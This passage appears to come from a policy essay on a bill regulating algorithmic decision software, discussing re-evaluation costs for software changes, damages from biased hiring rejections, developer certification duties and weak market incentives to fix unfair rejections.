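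The bill also makes some repairs expensive, because a material change to the software has to go through the pre-release evaluation again and may need another audit. The repeat evaluation can be limited to the effects of the change, and testing a repair before twenty employers rely on it is reasonable. But rewriting the instructions might not count as a material change, so a developer in a hurry would be tempted to rewrite them even when the model needs retraining.

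But a developer also wants a product that works, and one customer's report can protect the other nineteen. The company behind the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied repeated their analysis and helped look for a remedy. Early warning can also save money. If a court awarded the bill's minimum of $15,000 to each of the 58 women who lost interviews over 28 months, one warehouse would generate about $870,000 in damages. The bill also requires both companies to certify, based on their evaluations, that the software is not likely to cause harm. A developer with a damning summary could hardly certify that honestly.

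These incentives are stronger when customers notice the fault. A doctor who sees a wrong dose in a note will complain, and the hospital may change vendors. An employer that fills its jobs with good workers has no such reason to complain about good applicants the system rejected. Developers therefore have the weakest commercial incentive to fix unfair rejections, and a legal duty to reply to each summary would matter most for those cases.
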